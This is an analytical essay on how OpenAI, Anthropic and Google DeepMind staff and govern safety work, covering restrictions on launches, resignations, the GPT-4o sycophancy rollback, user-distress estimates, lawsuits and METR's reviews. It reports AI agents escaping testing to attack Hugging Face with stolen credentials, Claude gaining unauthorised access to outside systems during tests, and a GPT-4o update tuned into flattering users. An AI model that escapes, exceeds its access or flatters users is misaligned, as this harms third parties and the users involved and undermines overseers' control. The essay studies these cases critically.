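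Supporters of embedding can fairly point to how quickly OpenAI restricted its most advanced model. It did so within days of evaluators finding worrying results, and soon after it had reportedly split up the team most closely associated with such decisions. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, happened while Preparedness was still a separate team. That team may not have been responsible for securing test environments, but its existence didn't prevent the escape.

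The slowdown's timing makes it weaker evidence for the new structure than it first appears. Preparedness staff had spent years developing the framework and its tests, and would not have lost that expertise in a week. Repenning and Sterman's grace period would apply here, since a company can benefit from past preventive work for some time after it stops investing in it. Outside pressure was also unusually high, so executives might have slowed Astra under any structure. House Democrats had written to OpenAI about rogue agents, and a second escape just before a share sale would have been very expensive.

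OpenAI has not said who made the decision. The most useful record would show when an evaluator first warned of a problem, who could have overruled the evaluator, and how long the company took to act. Outsiders would also need to know about warnings that did not lead to a pause, because companies rarely mention the launches they nearly stopped.

The slowdown counts against a simple version of the underfunding argument. OpenAI's annual revenue was more than $40 billion, so a delay that cut revenue by 5% for a month would cost about $170 million. The company accepted some such cost before Astra had caused any public disaster. But the budget rule would also predict this choice after the Hugging Face attack, because the attack had raised OpenAI's estimate of what the next incident might cost.

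In a second case, around the end of September, OpenAI shelved an Astra launch after the model failed the company's own safety tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. The reorganisation that moved safety under research was then two months old. Two acts of restraint in that time make it hard to argue that the move had removed OpenAI's ability to stop a launch, but they can't show whether a separate team would have stopped more launches or caught the problems sooner.

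### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned in the same week as the shelved launch and explained his reasons in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next".

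Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, watching for problems and improving the safeguards. He wrote that this trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as models became more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)).

*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's case for releasing models as it develops them. OpenAI argues that AI improves in a continuous series of steps, and that each system teaches developers how to make the next one safe. A company that kept everything in the laboratory would learn less about how people misuse its products, and might release a much more powerful model without that experience.

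This argument works as long as each failure is small enough to learn from. If every launch carries a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one over 12 launches is 46%. The lessons may be worth it if such failures embarrass the company and hurt few people, but they can't justify a failure that disables hospitals, a danger Robinson raises. The attack on Hugging Face also happened during testing, so keeping a model away from the public no longer guarantees that its failures stay inside the company.

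Robinson wanted frontier labs to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). The aim was to keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

Layers of safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each fail independently one time in ten, all three will fail together one time in 1,000. A 1% chance that something disables all three at once raises the risk from 0.1% to about 1.1%. At an AI lab, a rushed launch could be such a common cause, because the same deadline can shorten the tests, the security review and the work on monitoring.

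The comparison is limited because engineers understand what happens inside a reactor far better than researchers understand what happens inside a large AI model, and because AI agents, unlike reactors, can look for ways around their safeguards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, used stolen credentials to get in. Robinson seems aware of the gap in knowledge, since he calls for a new science of keeping dangerous autonomous systems under control and doesn't think new laws would be enough.

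OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and test systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. Constantin reports that it also said it was ensuring its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Those measures would add some of the layers Robinson wants, but they mostly do not address his complaint about the pace of launches. The August pause and the shelved launch partly address it.

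### Three dismissals and outside review

Robinson chose to leave. Two days before his essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three other members of its safety staff. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the two events.

The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang was a program manager. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had asked to review the attack independently. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

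On 8 October they published a four-page letter denying wrongdoing. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes their accounts, which differ:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job".
- Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.
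- Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. The letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and he believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

They also denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to The Information, a news site that had published an article on the subject in September.

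OpenAI stood by its decision. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its information policies, and it did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A lab has good reasons to guard some information, since details of a model with dangerous cyber abilities could help attackers. The statements about Korbak may be compatible, because OpenAI could have accepted that he should talk to METR and still objected to something he sent. Wang's account, if accurate, doesn't involve an outside group, which makes it harder to treat the three cases as one dispute over METR.

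The dismissals could discourage outside review even if OpenAI was right about every violation. An outside evaluator depends on employees who know which records exist and which results look strange. If those employees don't know what they may share, and have just seen a colleague in that role escorted from the building, their safest choice is to share less, and the evaluator may never learn what is missing. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access.

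Safety staff at OpenAI have an advantage that trust and safety workers rarely had. Top AI researchers are so scarce that companies have offered some pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and executives worry about losing them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to back a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI says its positions are based on what it sees in its own technology.

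In terms of the budget rule, the threat of resignations makes neglecting safety more damaging to the company. But that leverage belongs mainly to people whom rivals would pay very highly to hire. It may do little for a program manager or someone who answers auditors' questions.

OpenAI and its evaluators could sign an agreement that specifies what evaluators may see, gives them direct access to the relevant records, and names someone outside the research division to settle disputes about confidential material. Employees who followed the agreement could not then lose their jobs for cooperating, and those who ignored it could not claim the rules were unclear. The auditor in Meta's 2026 settlement gets its access from a binding legal agreement, whereas METR got its access because OpenAI invited it.

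METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack in late August, before the dismissals, so OpenAI had given it enough access to do substantial work. If the evaluators who review the next incident list what they asked for and what OpenAI refused, outsiders can see whether that access has shrunk.

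## ChatGPT users in distress and the data OpenAI acted on

OpenAI promised compute in 2023 for research on future AI systems, but staff responsible for ChatGPT's safety also needed evidence of how conversations were affecting users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The updated model also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some testers had noticed before the launch that something was wrong, but OpenAI's measurements showed that users liked the new version.

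### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of a failed launch. To refine a model, OpenAI has it answer many prompts, scores the answers using several "reward signals", and trains the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often marks a real mistake, but users also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial by itself.

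The update went through four main kinds of check.

| Check before launch | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Conversations with expert testers | Whether the model behaved as intended | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
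| Live comparison (an A/B test) with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some worried more about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed favourable numbers against the testers' vague unease and launched the update because users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

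A live comparison would be poor at detecting serious harm to a small group even if everyone rated the model accurately. Suppose an update raises satisfaction by one percentage point among 99.85% of users, while the other 0.15%, all previously satisfied, become dissatisfied. Average satisfaction still rises by 0.85 points. Real ratings could mislead even more, because someone with a delusion may give a thumbs-up to an answer that confirms it.

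OpenAI's decision looks more obviously wrong now than it did at the time. If expert testers say that most new models feel slightly off, a company that always waits for them to be happy will delay many harmless updates. The testers' warnings would have carried more weight if OpenAI had kept a record of how often their earlier warnings proved right. It could also have delayed the update for a few days and asked the testers to work out what was bothering them.

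OpenAI acted quickly after the launch. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and began fully withdrawing the update on Monday. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of bad advice could reach many vulnerable users. In its first explanation, quoted in a 2025 post on its community forum also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

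OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the live comparison looked good. The second promise matters more, because any set of tests will miss some problems that a tester might notice.

### What staff need to see in long conversations

A single message often reveals little about someone's mental health. A user might mention not sleeping, then describe a special mission, and a week later write that their family has turned against them. Together, these messages could be signs of mania. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over many messages, or buried in ordinary conversations.

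To detect such a pattern, a safety team needs complete conversations, with the messages in order, and a way to link one user's separate chats. It also needs clinicians to label examples, and an estimate of how common the same signs would be without the product. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. It also admitted that its classifiers, the software that flags dangerous content, had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

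OpenAI later gave ChatGPT "safety summaries", which record earlier signs of risk so that the model can take them into account. In internal tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. This result is encouraging because many of the safety measures that Facebook tested reduced engagement, but a preference test doesn't measure how long people keep using the product.

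Privacy concerns mean OpenAI can't solve its detection problem simply by having more people read chats. People tell ChatGPT things they might not tell a friend. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action by two users who allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

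Deletion creates another gap in the data. In 2025 OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it, and it offered some business customers contracts under which it kept no conversations, so staff couldn't review them later. Both practices protect users, but they can erase the record of how a gradual decline began. If someone's condition worsens over three months and staff can see only the last 30 days, they may conclude that the person was already ill when the conversations began.

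Software can find patterns in chats without anyone opening individual ones. Anthropic built a tool called Clio that has a language model summarise each conversation and leave out identifying details. It groups similar summaries, has a model describe each group, and discards any group that comes from too few users. Staff might then see that more people are asking for help with insomnia, without knowing who they are.

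The protection for small groups makes rare problems harder to find. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a random sample of 10,000 users will contain about seven of them. With a hypothetical minimum group size of 50, the tool would hide them all unless the sample included at least 71,000 users. The tool also summarises each conversation separately, so it could miss a decline that unfolds over several chats. This kind of tool is better suited to a team looking for new problems than to one trying to help a particular person.

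### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, gave the company's first estimates of how many people show serious signs of distress while using ChatGPT. The next table converts its percentages into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users reported in Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025).

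| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, and about 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

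OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used an automated system to look for the signs in real conversations. It warned that small differences in method could change the results substantially because conversations with these signs are so rare. It also had to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of them.

The measured share depends on both kinds of error:

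measured share = (share of real cases found × true share) + (false-alarm rate × share of users without the problem).

OpenAI did not publish these error rates with its estimates. The table below uses invented rates to show how many people might really have had conversations about suicidal planning or intent, assuming OpenAI had not corrected its 0.15% figure for errors.

| Real cases the system finds | False alarms among other users | True number of people |
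|---|---|---|
| All | None | 1.2 million |
| Half | None | 2.4 million |
| 70% | 1 in 2,000 | 1.1 million |
| 70% | 1 in 1,000 | 570,000 |

If the system had a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, most of the people it flagged would not be at risk. But the number of people at risk is large on any of these assumptions. If 1.2 million people a week have such conversations and ChatGPT responds badly to 1% of them, 12,000 people get a bad response every week.

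These estimates don't show that ChatGPT causes distress. Many people would have had the same thoughts without it, and some may have turned to it because they were already unwell. OpenAI also cautioned that later estimates might not be comparable because its methods were still changing. If the estimate fell from 0.15% to 0.10%, the cause could be a new definition rather than less distress among users. Applying the old and new methods to the same week's data would show how much of the fall came from the change in method.

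### Whether ChatGPT's answers improved

OpenAI published the estimates along with evidence that a 3 October update had improved ChatGPT's answers. It estimated that answers falling short of its standards had become 65 to 80% less common in recent real conversations. It also tested the updated GPT-5 on deliberately difficult conversations, using an automated grader and clinicians.

| Subject | Acceptable answers before and after the update, according to the automated grader | Fall in failures, according to the automated grader | Fall in poor answers compared with GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
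|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% → 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 94% | 42% |

The automated grader compared the update with an earlier GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, so the last two columns measure slightly different things. I would still trust the clinicians' smaller figures more, because OpenAI used its guides both to train the model and to grade it, and a model can learn to satisfy a set of rules without becoming as helpful as its score suggests.

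The clinicians were also an imperfect standard, agreeing on whether an answer was acceptable 71 to 77% of the time. If half the answers were acceptable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians were only about halfway between guessing and full agreement. Some of that disagreement is probably unavoidable, since therapists also differ over how to respond to a patient.

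### What changed after the Raine lawsuit

In late August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. The sycophantic update cannot have been the cause, because OpenAI released it after he died. The lawsuit still greatly increased public pressure on OpenAI to explain how it treated users in distress.

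| Work at OpenAI | When it became public | Before or after the suit |
|---|---|---|
| Research on emotional use of ChatGPT | By April 2025 | Before |
| Promise to add sycophancy tests to the launch process | May 2025 | Before |
| Development of better tests for distress | Early August 2025 | Before |
| Plan to send some distressed users' chats to reasoning models | September 2025 | After |
| Estimates of how many users show signs of distress | October 2025 | After |
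| Emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies added to standard safety tests | October 2025 | After |

OpenAI's work on distress began before the Raines sued. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company was already trying to establish better tests when it launched GPT-5, a few weeks before the suit. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a 120-day plan that OpenAI published on 2 September, when it was already beginning to send some conversations to models that apply its safety rules more consistently. Few companies could design and build such a system in the week after the suit, so some of the features OpenAI announced afterwards must have been in development earlier.

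The lawsuit may have made OpenAI move faster and publish more. The company published its first estimates two months later, giving outsiders a much better idea of the size of the problem. But the failed GPT-4o update had already embarrassed OpenAI, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the lawsuit contributed.

The staffing figures in these announcements are for outside clinicians, not employees. In September OpenAI planned to consult more than 90 physicians on mental health, and by late October more than 170 clinicians had helped with the work. They wrote model answers, rated responses and advised on policy. They could improve the tests, but OpenAI did not describe them as having the power to delay a launch.

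### The lawsuits by late 2026

Other families soon sued. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a case filed that November in which the plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o for the suicide of Zane Shamblin, aged 23. A California court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

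The Raines argue that ChatGPT is a defective product that did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under strict product liability, a company can owe damages for a defective design even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would leave the families relying on claims such as negligence.

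Whether courts treat ChatGPT as a product could change OpenAI's incentives to do research. In negligence cases, OpenAI's lawyers have the same reason as Meta's to discourage research that might document a danger. If ChatGPT counts as a product, not knowing about a design defect is a much weaker defence, and OpenAI has more to gain from finding the defect first.

Better detection also creates new duties, or at least new arguments about them. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The claim that it could not have known becomes harder to defend as OpenAI gets better at recognising threats to others, which its safety summaries are meant to do. It would then have to decide when a suspicion is strong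 enough to justify telling the police about a private conversation.

Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The ruling does not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026).

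States have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of promising safety while its products caused harm. The states cite rushed testing and OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research as evidence. If they win on that point, breaking a public promise to fund safety could become expensive, and companies might respond by keeping such promises or making fewer of them.

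Most of the coordinated cases concern GPT-4o, but one of the newest concerns OpenAI's later safeguards. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, six months after OpenAI announced its improvements. His father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, also filed suits for two adults who say that months of conversations with ChatGPT led to psychosis. These are allegations, and a few cases can't show how often the newer safeguards fail, but they give courts a reason to ask how ChatGPT performed in complete conversations as well as in OpenAI's tests.

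### Zoë Hitzig's warning about advertising

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over the company's introduction of ads in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. Her New York Times essay was titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit" (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads*, 2026).

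Hitzig does not object to all advertising and accepts that AI models are expensive to run. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports her concern that users have given ChatGPT an "archive of human candor", including medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, which advertisers could use to manipulate people. She also expects that once OpenAI depends on ads, it will have a growing financial reason to break its own rules, as she believes Facebook did.

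Ads make heavy users more valuable to OpenAI. If ads bring in half a cent per message, a free user who sends ten messages a day earns OpenAI $1.50 a month, and one who sends 100 earns it $15. A subscriber pays $20 a month however much they write, so heavier use adds costs but no revenue. With ads, a feature that encourages an emotionally dependent user to take a break could therefore reduce revenue. Safety staff would then face the kind of argument that Facebook's integrity teams often lost.

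Altman defended ads as a way to provide AI to people who can't afford a subscription, according to Entrepreneur Loop's *OpenAI Faces Mounting Criticism as ChatGPT Introduces Advertising*. OpenAI had also said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see users' conversations. Altman's argument is serious, because a free service can help people who have no other source of advice. But OpenAI could keep both promises and still earn more from longer conversations, so it still has an incentive to keep people talking.

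ChatGPT carried no ads in April 2025, when OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o because users approved of it. This complicates Hitzig's argument. A company that sells subscriptions also wants its users' approval, so dropping ads would not remove the pressure towards sycophancy, although ads could well add to it.

OpenAI already estimates how many users show signs of emotional reliance on ChatGPT. To measure how much ads add to that reliance, it could withhold them from a randomly chosen group of free users for a year and compare that group with free users who saw ads. If reliance rose more among those who saw ads, safety staff would have a figure to weigh against the advertising revenue.

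## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI staff safety work

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI compete with OpenAI for the same customers, chips and researchers, but their safety teams differ considerably, so competition alone does not decide how much a frontier lab spends on safety. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, presents safety as its reason for existing. Google DeepMind's safety researchers work inside one of the most profitable companies in the world. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the team in charge of preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025.

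### Headcount, compute, papers and spending

The xAI figure comes from The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, which cites two people and reports that similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of staff. Comparing xAI's team with these is more informative than comparing it with the roughly 200 people who work on all kinds of safety at OpenAI, because these teams do the same job.

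Growth rates alone don't show what share of a lab's staff works on safety. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) reports that the lab's AGI safety and alignment team grew 39% in 2023 and another 37% so far in 2024, a combined 90% in under two years. But if the rest of a lab tripled while its safety team grew that much, safety's share of the staff would fall by more than a third.

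Share of compute would be a better measure of research than headcount, since many experiments need chips more than people. However, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) counts compute and training information as commercially sensitive. A published percentage can also be ambiguous, as OpenAI's 20% promise showed.

Published papers are easy to count, but it is hard to decide which ones are about safety. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also asked how much each kind of research would make the companies' products more useful, because companies already have a commercial reason to do research that improves their products.

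Training models on human feedback is the standard example of safety research that made a product both safer and much easier to sell. Alignment researchers developed the method to make AI systems do what people want. When OpenAI applied it to language models in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of a model more than 100 times larger trained without it.

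Suppose a lab publishes 100 papers, of which ten concern only safety, 20 serve both safety and capability, and 70 concern only capability. Safety's share is 30% if the mixed papers count as safety work and 10% if they don't. If the lab withholds 50 of the capability papers to keep them from competitors, the 30% share doubles to 60% without any additional safety research.

Safety spending is just as hard to define. Anthropic filed for a share sale in October 2026, and American accounting rules require such companies to disclose their total research and development costs, but not how much they spent on safety. Labs could make comparison easier by agreeing on one narrow category, such as testing for dangerous abilities, and letting an outside auditor check how many staff and how much compute each lab assigns to it.

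### Anthropic's case that safety supports its mission and sales

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the company's strategy a "race to the top". Anthropic sells models to pay for staying at the frontier, where he argues it puts far more pressure on other companies to copy its safety practices than it could if it fell behind. This argument makes commercial success part of the safety mission, so it can justify almost any spending that keeps Anthropic ahead.

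Safety work can also help sales directly, since businesses want a model that follows instructions and doesn't damage their systems. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have denied any inherent conflict between safety and capability. They say more powerful models are mostly better at following users' intentions, although the consequences can be worse when they don't.

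This version of "safety enables profit" is convincing for reliability, which customers notice, but less so for safeguards that refuse a paying customer's request or delay a product.

Amodei's defence of Anthropic relies mostly on choices that cost it money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, in which he lists Anthropic's support for the California AI safety law SB 53, its strict filters on dangerous biology, the delay of its Mythos model, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Such choices are better evidence of a company's priorities than profitable ones, which a company with no interest in safety would also make. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of these choices.

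Calvin's list of counterexamples includes $500 billion of compute deals and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei called both ordinary business, but they show that Anthropic can afford large research projects, since 1% of the value of those deals would buy $5 billion of compute for safety work.

### The abandoned promise to pause

Calvin also objected to a change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

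Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) broadly replaces the promise with commitments to disclose information. It has sections on regular risk reports, a safety roadmap and external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

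A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic pauses and its rivals don't, it loses customers and influence, and someone else may build the same dangerous model a few months later. If every lab paused, each would lose less and the risk would fall further. Amodei has defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility.

The change still weakens the claim that safety helps sales, because if the protections paid for themselves, tougher competition would be a reason to keep them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises were worth much. A safety team could cite the old rule in an argument with a product manager, but under the new one it has to persuade executives that a particular pause is worth the cost.

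Anthropic did slow down later without the old rule. According to Nolan, it took steps to pause training while it investigated why Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests, though it was reportedly still working on more powerful models. The pause shows that executives can restrain the company when they choose to. But when pausing is voluntary, outsiders can't identify a broken promise if a company keeps training.

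### What METR could see

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and called on other frontier labs to do the same. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR had already begun reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, and its access varied from one review to the next.

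| Review published | What METR used | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, on automated research | The February report and some non-public material | Risk was very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
| 20 October 2026, on misalignment | Only the internal version of the August report | Risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited |
| 5 November 2026, on automated research | A private version of the August report and extensive internal data | Risk was low, but models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

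In the May review, METR (2026) criticised a small staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its Claude Opus 4.6 model couldn't automate research. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone, but evidence gathered after the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded it that Anthropic was right.

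The October review concerned misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers didn't intend. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with "low" as their best guess. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

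The reviewers' reason for agreeing that the risk is low is only temporarily reassuring. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, but Anthropic's business depends on making its models more capable. As they improve, the case for safety has to rest more on alignment training and monitoring, which the reviewers did not credit as the main reason for the low risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They didn't have employee-like access, which Anthropic announced after they had started work. They saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed only minor points in response to the company's comments.

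Anthropic used its redaction rights much more in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. The aim was reasonable, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important gaps. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR itself said could plausibly be read in several ways.

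The early warning threshold in the table comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated version of its threshold for automating that research, so Anthropic both sets the threshold and decides, at least initially, whether a model has crossed it.

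Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to supervise it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges also notes that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors get their authority from the law.

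METR's published criticisms are evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic does. But METR can only criticise a launch and has no authority to stop it. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, which reduces its dependence on one group's judgement.

### What Anthropic's own staff missed

Anthropic's employees can see far more than METR could, but they still have to know where to look. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

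Anthropic had found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the detailed logs of what a model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this quick search missed another set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting data that METR had requested, and then found a fourth incident, from January, before METR had analysed anything.

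Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further cases of similar severity. At one minute per flagged transcript, human review would have taken about 77 years of full-time work. Safety staff working at this scale need compute as well as permission to see the data. They also need other checks on the AI reviewer, which may share blind spots with the model under investigation.

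According to ai.rud.is, the August risk report revealed that Anthropic had also failed to notice an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that flag dangerous requests, which affected its assessment of risks from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the mistake. But if a lab with a strong reputation for safety can miss such a gap, outsiders should be cautious about judging how well a safety team works by its size.

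### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind doesn't have to sell AI models to survive. Its parent company, Alphabet, makes more than $100 billion a year in profit, mostly from advertising. A hypothetical safety team of 100 researchers, at an assumed $1 million each per year, would cost about 0.1% of that profit, so money alone would be a poor reason to keep the team small. Chips, time before launch and senior executives' attention are harder to allocate to safety because Google's products need them too.

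Shah and his colleagues wrote that in 2024 their team did alignment research and tested models for dangerous abilities. The team belonged to a larger organisation under Dragan that also did the safety training for Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Dragan could therefore move staff and findings between long-term research and the current product. The danger is that an urgent problem with Gemini will always seem more important than research that may not matter for years.

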